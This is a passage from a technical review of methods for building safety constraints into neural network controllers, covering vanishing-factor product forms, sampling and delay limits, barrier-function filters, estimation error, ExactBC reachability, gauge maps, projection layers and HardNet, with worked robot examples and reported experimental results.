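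Massiani and colleagues argue that a learned constraint doesn't have to be accurate everywhere if it only has to correct one controller. On a simulated hovering craft with one state and one action, their method learned from 196 samples and four failures. It missed 43% of the safe combinations of state and action, yet the resulting commands differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the action range. When they replaced the original controller with one that chose actions at random, the method had to learn nearly the whole safe set. The product form's guarantee is meant to hold for all network weights, so it is closer to the random case, and errors anywhere along the boundary matter.

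### Commands that arrive in steps

A digital controller reads the state at intervals, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. For the wheeled robot without drift, an interval of length Δt changes the position from x to

x + Δt·xN = (1 + ΔtN)x.

Since the speed is constant during the interval, this update is exact. The new position is non-negative only if ΔtN ≥ −1. With Δt = 0.1 seconds and N = −15, the robot moves from x = 1 to x = −0.5. In continuous time, the same network would keep slowing the robot so that it never reached the line. If the output stays at −15 and the designer has not clipped the factor at zero, the robot crosses the line at every step, moving next to 0.25 and then to −0.125. Below N = −20, the jumps grow with each step.

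The guarantee therefore covers any network whose output stays within 1/Δt, rather than any bounded network. This limit is 10 at ten readings a second and 100 at a hundred. The designer has to build it into the network, because training could otherwise push the output past it.

Delay lowers the cap further. If each command uses the reading from one interval earlier, a robot that starts from rest is certain to stay inside only if M ≤ 1/(4Δt), or 2.5 at ten readings a second. With N = −5, which is safe without the delay, the robot's successive positions are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.25, so it ends up outside.

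Checking the constraint only at each reading can also miss violations between readings. Suppose the mass is 1 centimetre from the wall, approaching at 0.34 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared. At the next reading, 0.1 seconds later, it is on the permitted side, 1 millimetre from the wall, but between the readings it went 1.6 millimetres past the wall. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) tightens the barrier condition by a margin that the computer recalculates at each reading, so the constraint holds throughout the interval, provided that some input satisfies the tighter condition. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) instead includes the held input in the definition of the barrier function, and covers constraints of higher relative degree.

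Suppose the mass is approaching the wall at 3 metres per second. In the worst case, the controller has just commanded it to accelerate towards the wall at 5 metres per second squared. During the next 0.1 seconds, the mass travels 0.325 metres and speeds up to 3.5 metres per second. It then needs another 1.225 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 1.55 metres, compared with 0.9 metres for a controller that reacts instantly.

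### Filters that stop working at some states

The experiments on digital implementation mostly concern a close relative of the product form, a filter that corrects a command only as much as the barrier condition requires. This method relies on the command affecting h'. At a state where the command has no effect on h', the condition holds either for every command or for none. If it holds for every command, the filter passes the network's command unchanged.

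An oval safe set for the mass also has states like this. Let h = 1 − x² − 2v², with x now measured from the middle of the track. When the mass is at rest at the left edge (x = −1, v = 0), the filter accepts any force, because force changes v and a small change in v around zero has no first-order effect on h. In continuous time, the filter would begin to correct the motion as soon as the mass started to move. If each command is held for 0.1 seconds, any force outside the range from 0 to about 0.5 takes the state out of the set.

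*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem in a simulation with a similar oval set and a thousand commands a second. The original controller's command was a constant −0.1. Once the state came near the line where the input has no effect on h, the filter's output began swinging rapidly between −3.20 and 2.04, and the state left the safe set.

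They then flew a Crazyflie, a quadrotor weighing 33 grams, with a filter that was supposed to keep it off the floor. The reported interval between commands was 0.167 seconds. The original controller asked for slightly too little thrust, by 5% of the drone's weight. The filter's corrections jumped between −14% and +37% of the weight, and the drone left the safe set. Three modifications helped:

- Near the problem states, the filter favoured a backup command, here the thrust for hovering. The swings shrank to between −0.16% and 2% of the weight, and the drone stayed inside.
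- Rotating the oval moved the problem states to where they did no harm. The drone passed close to them safely and ended up hovering inside the rotated set, without rapid switching.
- Replacing the oval with a smaller region bounded by five straight edges removed the problem states altogether. The drone briefly left the smaller region but stayed inside the original one.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) explains why the problem is common. Designers of control barrier functions (CBFs) usually assume that the relative degree is one everywhere, and often don't check. The assumption is false whenever the input acts in the same way at every state and a single smooth function describes a closed and bounded safe set, because that function must have states where the input has no first-order effect on it.

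Their repair uses several functions, chosen so that at every state in the safe set at least one responds clearly to the input. For the mass, they overlap two ovals centred on speeds of about −1.3 and +1.3. Each is insensitive to the force only at its own central speed, and both speeds lie outside the overlap. In simulation, the filter switched rapidly and violated the constraint with one oval, but not with two. A quadrotor flown at 60 commands a second showed the same difference.

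They also derive an upper limit on the sampling interval. The limit shrinks when the plant is faster, the permitted inputs are larger or the controller responds more steeply to the state. It is severe, and the simulation that met it ran at 10,000 commands a second. At 100 commands a second, the margins the theory required left no admissible command at some states. Without those margins, the two-oval filter behaved almost as well as before. Slower control may therefore be adequate in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

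The product form avoids this fault because h scales the network's command whether or not the command affects h'. With a zero fallback it still fails on the same oval, because a mass that reaches the boundary while moving outwards gets no braking. A spring-like fallback of −x/2 corrects this. With u = −x/2 + hN, the terms without N cancel and h' = −4vNh, so the oval is forward invariant in continuous time for any bounded network.

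### Noise added after the factor

During training, reinforcement learning often adds random noise to the commands so that the controller tries new actions. If the noise ξ is added before the multiplication, the robot's command is x(N + ξ), and the noise's effect shrinks to zero at the line. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the designer still has to cap N + ξ at 1/Δt.

If the noise enters after the multiplication, the command is xN + ξ. A robot on the line then has an even chance of crossing it at the next step. With noise of 0.1 metres per second and ten commands a second, each step moves the robot about 1 centimetre at random. After 10 seconds it is typically 10 centimetres from where it started, even if the network outputs zero. The factor can't prevent this drift, because the noise acts on the plant in the same way as the moving belt did.

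*SafeExplorer* (2026) measures the effect of noise on a different arrangement, in which a recovery policy takes over from the learner when necessary. The researchers added Gaussian noise to every action of a simulated running robot, including the recovery actions. The robot fell a mean of 164 times without noise, 182 times with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and 388 times with 0.10. Results varied widely between the ten training runs at each setting, so the difference between 164 and 182 means little. At 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery actions, the mean rose to 1,659.

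The remedy is to make the safeguard the last operation before the motor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes this arrangement for projection, with the safeguard placed between the policy and the plant so that the plant receives only safe actions. Noise in the motor itself enters after the safeguard, so the designer has to treat it as a disturbance.

### A boundary in the wrong place

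The controller computes h from an estimate of the state, so the factor is exactly zero at the estimated boundary, not the true one. If the robot's sensor overstates the distance from the line by 5 centimetres, the product form lets the robot go up to 5 centimetres past the line.

If the error never exceeds E, the designer can move the zero of the factor inwards by E. Write x̂ for the estimate and let

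u = max(x̂ − E, 0)·N.

Because x̂ is at most x + E, the factor is never larger than the true distance x. The robot's speed towards the line is therefore at most Mx, as in the original proof, even if the error keeps changing. The factor has to be clipped at zero. Otherwise, a robot on the line whose sensor reads −E gets a factor of −2E, and an output of M, meant to move it inwards, drives it over the line at 2EM. The margin can also make the robot stop short of the line, by up to 10 centimetres when E = 5 centimetres.

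When h depends on speed, the margin must also depend on speed. Suppose the position error is at most 5 centimetres and the speed error at most 0.2 metres per second. A mass that appears to approach at 3 metres per second may be moving at 3.2, so with braking of 5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance may be 12 centimetres longer than the measured speed implies. Adding the position error gives a total margin of 17 centimetres. With the earlier allowance for sampling delay, the safe distance becomes 1.76 metres, nearly twice the 0.9 metres that the ideal controller needed.

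A margin sized for the worst error wastes space when the estimate is good, and no fixed margin is enough if the error is unbounded. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) therefore makes the safe set depend on how uncertain the current estimate is. The method extends Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a controller can avoid failure despite the worst disturbance. The extended method enlarges the forbidden region by κ times the estimate's largest standard deviation and predicts how the uncertainty will change as the robot moves. For a position in the plane with Gaussian errors, if the estimate is outside the enlarged region, the true position is outside the original region with a probability of at least 86.5% for κ = 2 and 98.9% for κ = 3.

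In a simulation of a quadrotor passing an obstacle, an ordinary reachability filter that treated the estimate as exact collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs. Adding a fixed margin based on the sensor's long-run accuracy, with κ = 3, reduced this to 0.2%, and the estimation-aware filter had no collisions. A larger fixed margin also prevented all collisions, but it kept the quadrotor an average of 79 centimetres from the obstacle, compared with 49 centimetres for the estimation-aware filter.

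The probability applies to each moment separately. If the errors at ten moments were independent, a 98.9% chance of being safe at each would give an 89% chance of being safe at all ten. In a pursuit simulation with κ = 3, the estimation-aware filter collided in up to 2.5% of five-second runs, more than twice the 1.1% bound for a single moment. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that κ does not set the risk of a whole run.

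Other recent work assumes a known bound on the error and aims for certainty. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, a suitably strengthened barrier condition keeps the original safe set invariant when the error is small. When the error is larger, the condition keeps only an enlarged set invariant. van Wijk and colleagues handle estimation error and input limits together. They simulate the backup controller from the estimated state and surround the predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true one. If the whole envelope is safe, the true state is safe, and an input within the limits always exists. The proof requires bounded sensor noise, an accurate model and no disturbance acting on the plant.

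When the boundary is an obstacle instead of a straight line, the robot also may not know which way is inward. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two families of filters. The first evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state and subtracts a margin, and tends to allow collisions as the estimation error grows. The second looks for one command that is safe for every possible true state, and becomes too cautious when the obstacle is almost straight ahead, because some of those states call for steering left and others right.

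Their compromise assumes the worst case for the drift but uses the estimate to decide which way to steer. A check can then certify the chosen command, although not every command passes. They also trained a network to supply the margin, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the formal guarantee. With this learned version, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot crossed a field of obstacles despite position errors that had led to collisions with a standard barrier filter.

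## Does the vanishing factor make learning easier or harder?

The proofs so far hold for every network whose output stays within a cap, trained or not, so they don't show whether training will find a good controller. A vanishing factor helps because the network no longer has to learn the constraint, but it also reduces the network's influence near the boundary, which makes the network harder to train there. Most experiments on the benefit use a related form, in which the factor multiplies a learned safety score instead of a command.

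### A safety score that is exact at the final time

In *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024) apply the factor to Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Suppose a robot must avoid obstacles until time T, and let l(x) be its distance from the nearest obstacle, negative inside one. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value l takes between t and T if the robot starts in state x at time t and is controlled as well as possible. If a car is 10 metres from a wall and needs 7 metres to stop, V = 3, provided it has time to stop before T. Where V is negative, no control can prevent a collision by time T.

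V also yields a controller. At each state, the controller chooses the input u that maximises ∇V·f(x, u), where f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes. This input makes V rise as fast as possible, or fall as slowly as possible. Because the controller depends on the slope of V, it can produce a bad command where V is nearly correct but its slope is wrong.

V solves a differential equation, but computing it on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. DeepReach, an earlier method, instead trains a network to satisfy the equation at sampled states. At the final time the robot has no time left to move, so V(x, T) must equal l(x). DeepReach penalises errors in this condition, and its results depend on the weight of the penalty. Singh and colleagues build the condition in, using the form that Lagaris and colleagues introduced for differential equations:

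V(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t)O(x, t).

Here O is the network's output. V now equals l at t = T for any weights, so training needs no penalty term to enforce this. Singh and colleagues call the method ExactBC, for "exact boundary conditions". Its factor vanishes at t = T, not at the edge of a safe set, so the formula itself doesn't keep the robot away from obstacles.

They compared ExactBC with DeepReach and with a network that learns the difference between V and l without the factor. Each method learned V for four systems, with five random seeds per system. The table gives the average percentage of the state space that each method could certify at a 99.99% safety level. For the wheel and the rocket, which have to reach a target, the percentage covers the states from which they succeed.

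| System | State variables | DeepReach | l + O, no factor | ExactBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel rolling downhill | 2 | 44.1% | 41.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 35.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft avoiding each other | 9 | 62.3% | 55.1% | 68.6% |

The rocket has a small landing zone, so a small error in the final condition can spoil the whole solution. The aircraft result is weaker evidence because the 6-point gain is smaller than DeepReach's standard deviation across seeds (7.2 points). Adding l without the factor did worse than DeepReach on three of the four systems, so the gain doesn't come merely from giving the network a good starting formula.

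The factor fixes V at the final time but not how fast V changes there. Differentiating the formula shows that this rate is −O(x, T), which depends on the network's random initial weights. Singh and colleagues therefore first train O to be close to zero at t = T. For the aircraft, this step cut the standard deviation across seeds from 6.3 to 2.1 points and barely changed the average.

### What remains to verify

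V is exact at the final time, but the robot's safety depends on V at the start, which the network only approximates. The 99.99% level comes from a separate test that Lin and Bansal (2023) describe in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. The tester takes the states where the learned V exceeds a threshold, draws N of them at random, simulates the learned controller from each and counts the failures, k. A binomial formula converts N and k into an upper bound on the fraction of the set that is unsafe. If the bound is too high, the tester raises the threshold, which leaves a smaller set, and repeats the test.

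Lin and Bansal allow a 10⁻¹⁶ probability that an unlucky sample makes the bound wrong. Certifying a 99.99% level then takes about 368,000 simulations if none fail, and more if some do. Lowering the level can certify much more of the state space. In their three-vehicle example, going from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified share from 0.56 to 0.81.

Because of this test, two similar-looking solutions can have very different certified volumes. For the bicycle robot, ExactBC's learned set had about 95% of the true volume and DeepReach's had 92%. After correction for errors, ExactBC kept 61.1% of the state space and DeepReach kept 41.4%. Singh and colleagues suggest that narrow gaps between obstacles made DeepReach's errors worse, so it needed a larger correction.

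A 99.99% level means that at most one in 10,000 starting states, drawn in the same way as the test states, leads to failure. Those failures may all lie in one narrow gap that the robot uses every day. The simulation results also depend on the model being right, and the simulations covered only one second of motion for the bicycle, the rocket and the aircraft. The guarantee about the robot is therefore still probabilistic, even though the final condition on V is a hard constraint.

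### Smaller gradients near the boundary

In a controller of the form u = a + hN, changing a network weight changes the command by h times the resulting change in N. At h = 0.01, the gradient that reaches the network is a hundredth of its size at h = 1.

The vanishing factor can greatly slow learning where h is small. Suppose training compares the command u = hN with a known correct command u* and reduces the squared error (u − u*)². For simplicity, treat N at each state as a number that training can adjust freely. A gradient step changes N in proportion to h, and multiplying N by h scales the resulting change in u by h again, so the error shrinks at a rate proportional to h². With a step size of 0.1, the error halves in about three steps at h = 1 and about 35,000 steps at h = 0.01.

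A real network shares its weights between states, so training on states further from the boundary also changes N near it. This helps if the right raw output is similar in both places. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale each weight's total gradient over all the sampled states, and the states near the boundary still contribute little to that total.

In reinforcement learning, the controller has to infer the correct command from the reward. At h = 0.01, a change of 1 in N changes the command by only 0.01, which hardly affects the reward. Random variation from the rest of the run doesn't shrink with h and can easily hide this effect.

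Whether this matters depends on the command that the task needs. The squared error can be rewritten as

(a + hN − u*)² = h²(N − (u* − a)/h)².

The network has to match the quotient (u* − a)/h, and the training loss weights errors in N by h². If the best command approaches the fallback a(x) at least as fast as h approaches zero, the quotient stays bounded. The low weight near the boundary is then mostly harmless, because errors in N hardly change the command there. If the quotient instead grows near the boundary, the network must produce its largest outputs where the low weight makes training least effective at correcting them.

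### Matching the factor to the target

The same quotient matters for networks that solve differential equations. In *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems*, Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues (2026) study solutions of the form g + ρN for a class of linear equations that includes steady heat flow. As before, g matches the prescribed boundary values and ρ is zero on the boundary. N has to match (u* − g)/ρ, where u* now denotes the exact solution. They prove that this quotient is smooth right up to the boundary if the data and ρ are smooth and ρ rises from zero with a positive slope.

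For example, suppose u* − g equals x near an edge, where x is the distance from the edge. With ρ = x, the network only has to output 1. With ρ = x^1.5, it has to output 1/√x, which grows without limit near the edge. With ρ = √x, it has to output √x, which stays finite but is infinitely steep at the edge.

Tepakbong and colleagues tested all three powers of ρ on a problem about a particle in a disc. A force pulls the particle towards the centre while random kicks push it around, and the network has to learn how long the particle takes on average to reach the edge. Over four runs, the average error was 0.2% with ρ, 4.9% with a boundary penalty, and about 101% with either √ρ or ρ^1.5. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%.

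In a second problem, though, a badly shaped factor did better than the penalty. The network had to learn the probability that a molecule reaches one state before another. On a measure that includes errors in slope, the error was 23% with ρ^1.5, 99% with the penalty and 1.5% with ρ.

Their theory also explains how a penalty can be small when the errors in slope and curvature are large. On a disc of radius 1, they add to the exact solution a ripple with k waves around the edge and a height of 1/k. The ripple satisfies the equation inside the disc, so it adds only to the boundary penalty. For k = 100, the training error is 0.00005, but the squared error including first and second derivatives is at least 155. When the boundary values are exact, however, a small error in the equation guarantees a small error in the solution and these derivatives.

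They use this to bound the error in terms of the number of training points. For a smooth problem in two dimensions and a network with one hidden layer, using ten times as many points roughly halves the error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest error at those points, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. It also covers only linear equations, so it doesn't apply to ExactBC, although ExactBC's controller depends on slopes too.

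For a controller, this favours a constraint function with a nonzero slope on the boundary, which Nagumo's test requires anyway. Suppose the best pump rate for the tank falls in proportion to the space left, 2 − x. With h = 2 − x, the raw output can stay constant. With h = (2 − x)³, the raw output when the water is 1 centimetre below the 2-metre mark would have to be 10,000 times its value when the water is 1 metre below.

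### Factors that rise steeply

A designer can confine the loss of influence to a thin layer by using a factor that rises quickly from 0 to 1. Lee, Korolev and colleagues (2026) examine such factors in *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow*. Their networks compute slow flow through an array of fibres, with the fluid's velocity exactly zero on every fibre's surface. The factor is tanh(aℓ), where ℓ smoothly combines the distances to the fibres and a larger a gives a thinner layer.

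The flow equation contains second derivatives of the velocity. Write L for the factor. In one dimension, the second derivative of LN is

LN'' + 2L'N' + L''N.

Near a fibre, where the flow changes most rapidly, L is small and damps the first term. Making L steeper restores this term but enlarges L' and L'', which affect the other two terms. With 64 fibres and the steepest factor that Lee and colleagues plotted, the factor's second derivatives differed in size by up to seven orders of magnitude, with the extremes especially visible near the midpoints between neighbouring fibres. Lee and colleagues warn that this can unbalance the training and leave stripes in the solution. They base this warning on the formula and on plots of the factor rather than on a measured loss of accuracy.

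They still prefer the factor to a penalty. In their examples with a penalty, the gradient of the equation error was 100,000 to a million times larger than that of the boundary error, so the model hardly learned the condition on the fibres.

A controller's command doesn't contain second derivatives of h, so this problem doesn't arise in the same form. But a steep factor lowers the cap that digital control puts on the network's output. Suppose the wheeled robot's factor rises from 0 at the line to 1 at a distance of w and then stays at 1. With an interval of Δt between commands, the cap falls from 1/Δt to w/Δt. For w = 10 centimetres and ten commands a second, it falls from 10 to 1. The network has full influence everywhere beyond 10 centimetres, but the robot can never move faster than 1 metre per second.

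### What the network can still represent

A universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance, some large enough network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. A network that must be zero at a given point can't do this for every function. If the target is 0.5 at that point, the error there is 0.5, however large the network. For such networks, the theorem can hold only for targets that are zero at the same points.

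Pacifico and colleagues prove this restricted version for a finite number of points. They start with an ordinary network that is close to the target, so its errors at the prescribed points are small. They add one hidden unit per point and choose the output weights so that the new units cancel those errors exactly. Because the errors are small, the correction is also small everywhere else. Their method adjusts the output weights rather than multiplying the output by a factor.

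For the product form, a short argument covers the whole boundary. Suppose that u* − a is continuous and is zero on the boundary of a closed and bounded safe set. Reduce its size by half the tolerance everywhere, stopping at zero. The result is exactly zero in a strip along the boundary, so dividing it by h gives a continuous function, which an ordinary network can approximate. (Pacifico and colleagues note that projection layers can keep a universality guarantee as well.)

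This argument puts no cap on the raw output N, but the proof of safety needs one. Suppose the wheeled robot should slow down at a constant 0.5 metres per second squared as it approaches the line, so its speed at distance x should be √x. To match this speed to within 1 centimetre per second, N must reach 25 in size, and to match it to within 1 millimetre per second, N must reach 250. If N is capped at M, the error is at least 1/(4M) metres per second at some distance, no matter how many units the network has.

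Even without a cap, the controller cannot produce a command that differs from a(x) on the boundary. A robot patrolling along a wall, for example, needs to keep moving sideways near the wall. If the factor multiplies its whole velocity, the sideways motion slows down near the wall as much as the approach does. The designer can include the patrol speed in the fallback, or apply the factor only to the part of the velocity that points towards or away from the wall. If the wall is straight, the proof still holds with the second option, because sideways motion doesn't change h.

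Building a constraint into a network can make learning more efficient if the target satisfies that constraint. In the competing-species experiment of Pacifico and colleagues, the constrained network's error kept falling until it had 10,000 data points, while an ordinary network's error levelled off at about 500. Penalties and extra training examples at the four prescribed points changed the ordinary network's overall error by less than 20%. The ordinary network could represent every function that the constrained one could, so Pacifico and colleagues attribute the difference to training. A controller is likely to benefit similarly only if its designer has chosen a fallback close to the best command on the boundary.

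### Targets on the boundary

Many tasks call for a state right at the limit, such as a full tank. Suppose the water starts at 1 metre and the pump rate is (2 − x)N, with N at most 1. A pump that raised the level by a constant 1 metre per hour would come within a centimetre of the 2-metre mark in about an hour. With the factor, this takes at least 4.6 hours, and each further tenfold reduction in the gap takes at least another 2.3 hours. As with the wheeled robot and its line, the level never reaches the mark exactly, so no policy can earn a reward that training gives only for reaching it.

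A larger cap speeds up the approach. Without the factor, the wheeled robot can slow down at a constant 0.5 metres per second squared and get from 1 metre to within 1 millimetre of the line in 1.9 seconds. With the factor, matching those speeds as closely as possible takes 3.8 seconds for M = 2 and 2.0 seconds for M = 10. But the larger cap also requires more frequent commands and leaves less room for delay.

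The designer can also move the factor's zero slightly beyond the target if the real limit leaves room. With the factor x + 0.01 and M = 2, the robot can reach the line from 1 metre away in 2.3 seconds, but the network can also drive it up to 1 centimetre past the line.

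## How does multiplication compare with other ways of building in a constraint?

The plain factor slows the wheeled robot near its line in both directions, although only driving toward the line is dangerous. Other structures enforce the same constraint on a network while ruling out fewer safe commands.

Suppose the robot is 10 centimetres from the line, and its motor can drive it at up to 1 metre per second either way. The plant is x' = u, where x is the distance from the line in metres, and the designer imposes the barrier condition u ≥ −2x. At x = 0.1, the safe commands run from −0.2 to 1. The product form xN, with N between −2 and 2, can produce only commands from −0.2 to 0.2, so the robot can approach at the fastest safe speed but retreat at only a fifth of its top speed. The product form covers a third of the safe range at this distance and about 4% at 1 centimetre. On the line it allows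 only 0, though every command from 0 to 1 would be safe.

One-sided scaling, which applies the factor only to commands that point towards the line, covers the whole range here if N runs from −2 to 1. But it works only if zero is a safe command and the input is a single number. A plant with drift or several inputs needs a more general rescaling.

### Gauge maps

*Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) uses a rescaling of this kind, the gauge map, to control the frequency of an electricity grid. At each reading, the controller computes the set of safe commands, which must be a bounded region with flat sides, and takes a command inside it as the centre. The network outputs a vector v whose components all lie between −1 and 1, so v lies in a cube centred on zero. To get the final command, the controller moves from the region's centre in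 the direction of v, covering the same fraction of the distance to the region's edge as v covers of the distance from zero to the cube's edge.

With c for the centre, the command is

u = c + (‖v‖/γ(v))·v.

Here ‖v‖ is the size of v's largest component, and γ(v) is the factor by which the safe set, shifted so that its centre is at zero, must be scaled for its edge to pass through v. If the shifted set consists of the points w that satisfy Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ for every i, then γ(v) is the largest of the ratios Fᵢ·v/gᵢ, so computing it doesn't require solving an optimisation problem.

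For the robot at 10 centimetres, the middle of the safe range is 0.4 and its edges are 0.6 away, so u = 0.4 + 0.6v. As the network's output v goes from −1 to 1, u goes from −0.2 to 1. On the line, the safe range is 0 to 1 and the formula becomes u = 0.5 + 0.5v. The network can still control how fast the robot leaves the line, whereas with the plain factor its output would have no effect there.

The direction of v matters when there are several inputs. Suppose the robot can also move along the line at up to 1 metre per second. At 10 centimetres, the output (−0.4, 1) gives the command (0, 1), which moves the robot along the line at full speed. The plain factor would limit that speed to 0.2 metres per second. Tabas and Zhang prove that every command in the safe set corresponds to exactly one v, so a large enough network can approximate any safe policy.

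Their guarantee needs a linear model of the plant, a bound on the disturbances, and a set of states that some linear feedback can keep the plant inside despite those disturbances. A command is safe if the next state is certain to be in that set. The robot receives ten commands a second, and its belt moves at up to 0.1 metres per second, so the safe commands at 10 centimetres run from −0.9 to 1. At −0.9, the motor moves the robot 9 centimetres before the next reading, and the belt can move it the last centimetre. The barrier condition is much stricter, because it limits the speed of approach and not just the next position.

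Tabas and Zhang simulated a grid with three generators, three controllable sources such as batteries, and three loads. The generators' angles had to stay within 0.1 radians. The controller with the gauge map stayed within the limit throughout training and cost less to run than the linear feedback alone. A network trained with a penalty broke the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then broke it again in a test after training.

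### Projection layers and HardNet

A projection layer leaves a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. At 10 centimetres, it changes a raw output of −0.8 to −0.2 and leaves 0.5 as it is. With several inputs and several limits, finding the nearest safe command usually means solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits. The computer has to do this at every reading.

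Projection and rescaling also affect training differently. If the raw output changes by 0.01 at 10 centimetres from the line, the command changes by 0.001 under the plain factor and by 0.006 under the gauge map. Under projection, the command changes by 0.01 if the raw output is safe. It doesn't change if the raw output is unsafe, because all outputs below −0.2 give the same command. With several inputs, projection removes only the part of the change that points across the violated limit.

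Tabas and Zhang (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks*, compared a gauge map with a projection layer on a simulated plant with three states and two inputs, with the network planning five steps ahead. Over 100 starting states, the gauge map's plans were 0.7% above the minimum of the control objective, and the projection layer's were 1.0% above it. They suggest that projection pushes a policy towards the edge of the safe set even when the best command lies inside it. The gauge map was also sixteen times faster, taking 1.5 milliseconds per solution against 24 for the projection layer, which is a stronger result than the small difference in plan quality.

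Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid the quadratic program with a formula. They write the limits as b₁ ≤ Au ≤ b₂, where A, b₁ and b₂ may depend on the state, and correct the raw output N to

N + A⁺[max(b₁ − AN, 0) − max(AN − b₂, 0)].

The bracket measures how far each limit is violated, and A⁺ (the pseudoinverse of A) converts those amounts into a correction to the command. The formula moves each violated quantity exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged, so one correction cannot break another limit. The result isn't always the nearest safe command. If u₁ must be at least 0 and u₁ + u₂ at most 1, the nearest safe command to (−1, 1) is (0, 1), but HardNet returns (0, 0) because it leaves the sum unchanged at 0.

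The formula works only if at least one safe command exists and the rows of A are linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than there are inputs. A robot with two motors uses both available rows for the motors' own limits. If it also has to avoid a slanted wall, it needs a third row, and the formula no longer applies. For such cases, Min and Azizan describe a version that solves an optimisation problem.

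The HardNet paper also proves that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class arbitrarily closely, HardNet's corrected networks can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the limits. This holds because the correction can increase the distance between the network and such a function by at most a fixed factor, so a network that starts close enough remains close after the correction. The theorem assumes a closed and bounded region of states and an A that varies continuously.

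The theorem covers only targets that satisfy the barrier condition, so it is weaker for controllers than it may sound. A robot that slows down at a constant 0.5 metres per second squared and stops on the line is safe, but its velocity at distance x, u = −√x, breaks the condition u ≥ −2x everywhere within 25 centimetres of the line. HardNet with this condition misses the target velocity by up to 0.125 metres per second, the same as the plain factor with M = 2. HardNet's advantages over the plain factor are that it handles retreat and sideways motion better and can include a known drift.

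A constraint can also supply information that the data lack. In a function-fitting test, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The task prohibited outputs in certain regions. The mean squared error was 0.16 for HardNet and 1.85 for an ordinary network. Much of HardNet's advantage came from outside the training range, where only the constraints kept its output near the target.

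Gauge maps and projection layers also both require the safe commands to form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. A robot driving fast at a pillar may be safe only if it turns left or right at 0.3 radians per second or more. Projection then turns a raw output of 0.01 into 0.3 and one of −0.01 into −0.3, so a tiny change in the state can reverse the steering. A gauge map has no centre from which it could reach both sides. When the plant has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the barrier condition is a single linear inequality in u, so the commands it allows form a convex set, but it may rule out one of the two escape routes.

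### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared a gauge map and a projection layer that impose the same barrier condition. They also added a safety filter to a network that had already been trained with a penalty. The two simulated tasks were following a car travelling at 16 metres per second and steering two aircraft past each other. The table gives averages over five random starting states. Model predictive control, the last method in the table, plans several steps ahead and solves a new planning problem at every reading.

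| Controller | Car: cost | Car: solve time | Aircraft: cost | Aircraft: solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with penalty only (unsafe) | 640 | 0.04 s | 712 | 0.06 s |
| Same network, filter added later | 818 | 0.36 s | 2,558 | 1.28 s |
| Trained through a projection layer | 258 | 0.35 s | 1,901 | 1.30 s |
| Trained through a gauge map | 271 | 0.28 s | 2,158 | 0.74 s |
| Centre of the safe set only | 735 | 0.26 s | 3,496 | 0.69 s |
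| Model predictive control | 269 | 3.11 s | 1,347 | 44.1 s |

All the controllers except the unfiltered network stayed safe. Adding the filter after training more than tripled the objective that the aircraft's controller was meant to minimize, because the filter corrects each command without accounting for later effects. A network trained through the layer can learn to avoid states where the corrections raise that objective sharply. On the car task, training through the layer mattered far more than which layer was used. Five starting states are too few to detect a small difference between the two layers, and Yang and colleagues did not test the plain factor.

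The gauge map was only modestly faster than projection on the car task. Nearly all its time went on finding the centre, which required solving a linear program at every reading. Tabas and Zhang got a larger speedup in their 2022 experiment, much of it because they had worked out a simple formula for the centre in advance.

Min and Azizan found a similar pattern with a simulated vehicle steering around two oval obstacles. A filter applied to a controller designed without considering the obstacles scored 948 on the control objective, where lower is better. HardNet, trained with the correction in place, scored 519. Both had zero violations, but the filter took 579 milliseconds on the test set and HardNet took 2.7. A network trained with a penalty scored 480 but violated the barrier condition. Because that condition is stricter than avoiding a collision, the vehicle still avoided the obstacles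 in the plotted example. HardNet's extra layer lengthened training from 256 minutes to 370.

### A buffer that pushes back

The layers described so far need the plant's equations. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) needs only a simulator or a robot whose motion can be measured, provided that the simulator or robot always responds the same way to the same command. The method uses an algorithm that forces a network to be affine in a chosen region, so its output there is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each state variable. It places this region along the edge of the safe set and trains the network to push the state away from the edge.

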